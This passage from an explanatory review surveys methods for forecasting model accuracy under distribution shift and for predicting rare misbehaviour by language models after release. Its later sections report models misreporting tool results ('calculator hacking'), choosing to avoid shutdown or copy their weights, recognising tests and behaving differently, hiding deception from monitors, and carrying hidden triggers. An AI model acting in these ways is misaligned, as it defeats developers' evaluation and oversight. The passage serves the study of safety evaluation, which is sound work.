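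The disease may have become more common while still causing fever at the same rate. A fever rate of 84% then means that 90% of patients are ill, and the classifier is right for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88% of them. Or the hospital may be admitting more people with fevers, while patients with a fever are as likely as before to have the disease. Of the patients with a fever, 75% are ill, and of those without one, 87.5% are healthy. The classifier is then right for 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%. The records without diagnoses look the same in both cases, so a method that predicts the accuracy correctly in one case must be off by 11 percentage points in the other.

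Agreement depends only on the inputs and the networks, so a shift that changes only the correct answers leaves the agreement line unchanged and gives no warning. For the recommender system trained in the United States, agreement would not reveal a shift in tastes alone.

ATC and the agreement method do well on many benchmarks because their assumptions happen to hold there. The theorem doesn't make such success unlikely, but it means a user needs some reason to think the next shift will resemble those in the benchmarks.

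### Curves, reversals and shared mistakes

The accuracy line can bend when the training data contain a misleading cue. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets. Each dataset had a majority group that made up, for example, 90% of the training data, and a minority group that made up the rest. In one dataset, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so the minority group was outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The shifted test gave both groups equal weight.

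On the datasets with a misleading cue, the models' accuracies followed a curve even after the probit transform, while on those where the minority was merely rare, they fell on the usual line. Liang and colleagues confirmed the cause by strengthening the link between the cue and the correct answer while keeping the number of images and the size of each group fixed. The relation became more curved as the link grew stronger.

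Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. Suppose one model scores 95% on the majority and 60% on the minority, and another scores 97% and 50%. Familiar accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% for the first model and 92.3% for the second, but on the balanced test they score 77.5% and 73.5%. Choosing the model with the higher familiar accuracy would therefore mean scoring four points lower after the shift than the other model.

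In 2023 Teney, Lin and colleagues reported that models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data in several real-world datasets, a pattern earlier comparisons had almost never found. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this can also happen when the training data are noisy and the inputs contain irrelevant features. They prove that a linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data under certain conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features.

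The agreement method can also go wrong when models share a cue, since two bird classifiers that use only the background agree even on photographs that both get wrong. Liang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on all three of their datasets with misleading cues, where agreement was higher than accuracy and would have produced overestimates. On their datasets without such cues, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

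Networks can also make the same mistake because of their design. Rocha and colleagues trained several ReLU networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and tested them at distances outside the training range. The networks made large errors, but their predictions barely differed because they all followed nearly the same straight line.

### Whether a clean line is reassuring

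Many people took the accuracy line as evidence that misleading cues are rarely a serious problem in practice. They argued that if models relied on such cues, a model that learned them better would be more accurate on familiar data and less accurate after a shift, so the line would slope downwards.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. It derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a misleading cue, and shows that the accuracy line disappears when those conditions hold. A clean line therefore suggests that relying on the cue did not hurt accuracy on the test. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them. New photographs of cows on grass, taken with a different camera, would lower every model's accuracy a little and leave their ranking unchanged,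 while photographs of cows on sand could reverse the ranking.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks still showed a linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data, which suggests that these benchmarks are poor tests of reliance on cues. They recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that break the usual link between a cue and the correct answer.

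A test can also contain both kinds of example, and the average can then hide a drop in accuracy on the harmful kind. Suppose a cue is misleading in 60% of the shifted examples but not in the other 40%. Switching to a better model might lower accuracy from 70% to 65% on the first group and raise it from 40% to 80% on the second. Overall accuracy would rise from 58% to 71%, even though it fell on the group that contains most of the examples.

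Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in widely used benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a set of shifted examples on which models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be less accurate. They found coherent sets, some of which contained more than half of the shifted test data.

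A search like this might pick out examples that are hard for every model. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the researchers therefore separated the examples that models most often got wrong from those that involved a misleading cue. The accuracy line can still be useful for forecasting average accuracy over the same mixture of examples. But a forecast that is accurate for the whole test set can be badly wrong for a hospital or region whose cases come mostly from one of the hidden groups.

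Similar doubts apply to language models. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compare question-answering models' results on shifted tests with evidence about specific shortcuts such models are known to use. They challenge the common assumption that a shifted test captures the failures a model would have in real use.

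### Extending agreement to pretrained models

The agreement method works only if the networks make different mistakes. Networks trained from scratch usually do, but copies of one large pretrained model may remain too similar after light fine-tuning. If two copies agree on 95% of familiar inputs and 95% of shifted ones, the method predicts no loss of accuracy, even if both copies now make many of the same mistakes.

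*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests which differences between copies are enough. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained image model CLIP and two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M. In each experiment they varied one thing between copies: the random starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training examples, or which tenth of them each copy received.

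Only random starting weights in the final layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the copies agreed too often on shifted data. The table gives ALine-D's error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 66% for a true accuracy of 60% counts as a 10% error. The language models learned to answer questions about passages or to judge pairs of sentences, and the last three columns cover shifts in those tasks.

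| What differed between copies | Damaged CIFAR-10 images | Amazon passages | Reddit passages | New sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of training examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Combining different pretrained models also worked for language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models with up to 7 billion weights, and all of them fell on the same accuracy line despite their different pretraining data. With these models, ALine-D had an error of 3.6% on both the Amazon and the Reddit passages, compared with 24% and 19% for ATC and 7% and 9% for difference of confidences. On a reproduction of ImageNet, however, ATC had an error of 3.0%, compared with 8.4% for ALine-D.

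These comparisons leave out shifts where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less. A user could apply the same filter, since it requires no correct answers, but would have no reliable estimate for those shifts. The method also failed when the researchers used pretrained models without fine-tuning them. This is a serious limitation because most people who use current language models only prompt them. The researchers also didn't test long answers.

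### Predicting single answers across many systems

Entrants in a 2026 contest make a more detailed forecast by predicting the probability that a given AI system will answer a given question correctly. AIMS, a research lab at Stanford University, runs the contest as part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* defines a system as a model together with its reasoning setting and the software that runs it, so the same model in two different programs counts as two systems.

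Contestants train a predictor on public records of which systems answered which questions correctly. The organisers then test it on questions from benchmarks they have kept private. The predictor receives the question's text and a description of the system, such as its name, maker and release date, but can't run the system on the question. The new benchmarks are a distribution shift for the predictor, and often for the AI systems as well.

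The predictor can also learn from a few results on the new benchmark. The organisers give it 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of a system's results there, each time scoring it on questions whose results it hasn't been given. Contestants can write a program to choose which results to reveal.

The measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the system is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, while always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. The final score is a weighted average over the six stages, with weights of 0.1 for the first and last and 0.2 for each of the other four.

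The stages test different skills. Suppose a system answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly. A predictor that always predicts 0.8 has an average score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Estimating the 80% from 31 random results adds only about 0.005 to that score, so by the last stage a predictor can improve much further only by telling easy questions from hard ones. With no results, it has to estimate the difficulty of an unfamiliar benchmark from its questions and from how similar systems did on other benchmarks.

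This is a harder test than predicting average accuracy, but it still covers only benchmark questions with a right or wrong answer. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives 20 November 2026 as the entry deadline. No results appear to be public as of early December, so we don't yet know how much better the best predictors are than a constant guess.

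## From test queries to deployed systems

A company may test a language model on thousands of queries, or perhaps a million, before releasing it, but users may then send billions a day. Even if the test queries are typical of real ones, some real queries will be riskier than any in the test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent at this scale. Developers have tried to forecast such behaviour by extending a trend in the riskiest test queries, and by replaying real conversations with the new model before its release.

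### A line through the riskiest queries

Counting failures ignores how close the other queries came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information by estimating each test query's elicitation probability p. A query with p = 10⁻⁴ is more worrying than one with p = 10⁻⁶, although a test that samples one response to each will almost certainly record no failure for either. The method has four steps:

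1. Estimate p for every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −2.63 at p = 10⁻⁶ to −2.22 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.37 at 0.5.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, represents roughly a one-in-1,000 query.
4. Fit a straight line, log(frequency) = a × score + b, and extend it to rarer queries. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

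Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its frequency is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks as n grows, and every tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor.

Suppose the top one-in-100 query has p = 10⁻⁶ and the top one-in-1,000 query has p = 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. It falls to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have p of about 1.7%. For a million queries, the forecast is 6.5%. A developer could make this forecast without having seen any harmful responses, provided they had another way to measure such small probabilities.

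The line has some support from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the log frequency of high scores is nearly a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel case by loose analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so whether the line is straight for a particular model and behaviour has to be tested.

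### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which was 1.7% in the example. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the line in the example continued far enough, about one query in 2.4 billion would have p above 50%. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once:

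1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These measures can differ widely for the same model. If each of 100,000 queries has p = 10⁻⁵, the worst-query risk is only 0.001% and no query comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. An attacker who can repeat the most effective query benefits from a high worst-query risk, while aggregate risk matters more to a developer who fears even one catastrophic response.

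### Tests of the forecasts

Most of the tests concerned requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries intended to extract the information, and the researchers removed any that already contained the key term. They then calculated the probability that the tested model would respond with a specific harmful sentence, which takes one run of the model per query. The main test covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

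Another set of tests used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts, and some of the options involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere.

The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the top ten. The table gives the average absolute error in the base-10 logarithm, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

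| Behaviour | Quantity | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful sentence | Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Key term within the sentence | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misaligned choice | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a large one, equal to a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts in that test were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The errors for misaligned choices were much smaller, partly because the probabilities were already large. On questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

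For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the line's error in worst-query risk from 2.15 to 1.29. The log-normal method's error barely changed, from 2.10 to 2.03. With only 100 test queries, the line therefore had no advantage at this deployment size.

Even an imperfect forecast can guide a decision. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. They picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options' results differed by a factor of more than 100, they picked correctly 79% of the time.

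The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key term. The average log error was only 0.17. This approach takes a lot of compute, which the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues could reduce. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such forecasts could also use estimates from their splitting method.

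Angell and colleagues made their own forecasts for unseen queries, using 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests. If a share F of queries have elicitation probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases, and their predictions for the other 70% were accurate. This was an easier test than those of Jones and colleagues, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first. The random split also probably put paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

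### When the line is wrong

In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, so the forecasts extrapolated to a larger number of queries but not to a different distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it, but they hope past queries will represent future ones well enough to forecast many risks.

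Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail badly even without a distribution shift. They took 85,601 real user prompts that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, marks as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For each of eleven open models, they used 44 prompts at a time to forecast the highest probability in larger random sets. Each model's typical forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246 at the deployment size where it underestimated most. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

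This is a severe test because 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the figures describe each model's worst case. With more prompts, the error could change direction. For one small model and a similar score, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when based on 1,000 test prompts, and too high when based on 5,000 or 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the highest scores were approaching a ceiling while the line kept rising, but their further checks did not confirm this.

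Their analysis separates three sources of error:

- **Chance in the top scores.** The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average closer to one in 1,800. The scores therefore seem to rise too quickly with rarity, which tends to make forecasts too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.
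- **Curvature.** If the true relationship bends, the line can be too high or too low.
- **A missing kind of query.** Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an unusual and very effective attack. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

A more flexible curve can reduce the error from curvature, but it can't supply information about a kind of query that is missing from the test. A hidden trigger poses the same problem, and a smooth trend in the other queries doesn't reveal it.

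A small distribution shift can have a similar effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by common overall measures of distance and still differ by any amount in the score of their worst query. For example, adding two very dangerous queries per million hardly changes the distribution, but a deployment of a million queries will contain about two of them.

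The developer can partly correct for this by putting an upper bound on how much more common high-risk queries will become. If, for every high score, queries scoring above it are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can forecast for ρn queries instead of n. In the earlier example, allowing for a tenfold increase raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. Someone still has to justify ρ, and the line has to remain accurate for the rarer queries.

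Schwarzer and Niekum also propose changing the model to make it easier to forecast. They fine-tuned a small model that had to keep a password secret, using the forecast error as the training loss. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when they instead trained the model not to reveal the password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Earlier training on those prompts had seemed to work much better but had ruined the models, and most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks.

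### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can draw test queries from real conversations. OpenAI researchers described production evaluations of this kind in December 2025. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published a larger study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which compared forecasts with what happened after release.

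The method takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then labels the replies that contain any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each label is the forecast. After release, the same labelling measures the rates in real use. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

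The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is the observed rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, which serves as a forecast of no change.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
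| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In the 13 cases where the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction of change 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests of disallowed content, which use prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, predicted it 7 times.

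The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not clearly better than assuming no change. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours those will be. The forecasts also weren't made entirely in advance, because Williams and colleagues improved the procedure and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the observed rates.

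The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment using the same model. The replayed rates still differed from the real ones, which showed that most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what people ask. Rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, so recent conversations may give better forecasts.

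The method can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have detected it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

### Public data and agents

Researchers outside the company can't use its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

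With the public data, errors on the six behaviours most relevant to agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, were about 37 times as large as on the other behaviours. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, so it contains few situations in which these behaviours could occur.

Agents are also difficult to test with private data. An unreleased model's actions may depend on files or websites that have since changed, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from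 guessing. Without this help, the figure was 11.6%. The study doesn't compare its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, with observed rates for this kind of work.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can misrepresent real use even if its queries are well chosen, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations that seem real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Adding more test queries doesn't correct this error, and extrapolating a line through the highest scores carries it over to larger numbers of queries.

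Williams and colleagues measured how often this recognition occurs in GPT-5.2. They showed separate copies of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, including explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody would grade or oversee its work.

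| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (a coding benchmark) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

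A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, and neither proves that it changed its behaviour. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. However, a monitoring model judged that metagaming substantially influenced decisions in the tests for scheming and cheating, but hardly at all in real or replayed conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests on current models.

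Williams and colleagues at OpenAI similarly warn that a model's awareness of being tested could distort safety measurements, and that results from traditional tests may not correlate well with behaviour after release. Replayed conversations reduce this problem because they contain few clues that they are tests. Simulated tools could give agents such clues, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

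### What deployment data can and cannot check

Real use provides the ground truth that most forecasts lack, at least for behaviours that are common and easy to identify. OpenAI explains in its announcement of the method that the developer can repeat the measurements after release and compare them with the forecast. In the GPT-5.4 study, researchers searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that the search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and one that occurred in one conversation in 35,000 would appear about 20 times.

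Simulations can easily miss rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* cites this limitation as a reason to estimate rare behaviour separately. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favours risky conversations.

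A developer could also apply the line-fitting method to replayed conversations, which would better match its assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues propose continuing this after release. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model had come to failing, and the developer could update the forecast as new queries arrived. This might warn of a gradual increase in risk, but not of a single unusual query that causes a failure without earlier near misses.

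More data doesn't solve the problem of concealed misbehaviour. The labelling model often relies on the tested model's written reasoning to tell deception from an honest mistake. If that reasoning omits or disguises the model's intent, the labelling model may miss the deception both before and after release. The forecast and the observed rate could then agree closely even though both are far too low.

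Hilton's hypothetical model that misbehaves in 2032 would probably pass a test with replayed conversations. These would show few signs of being artificial, but none would contain the trigger. By the time the developer could collect conversations that did, users would already have encountered the failures.
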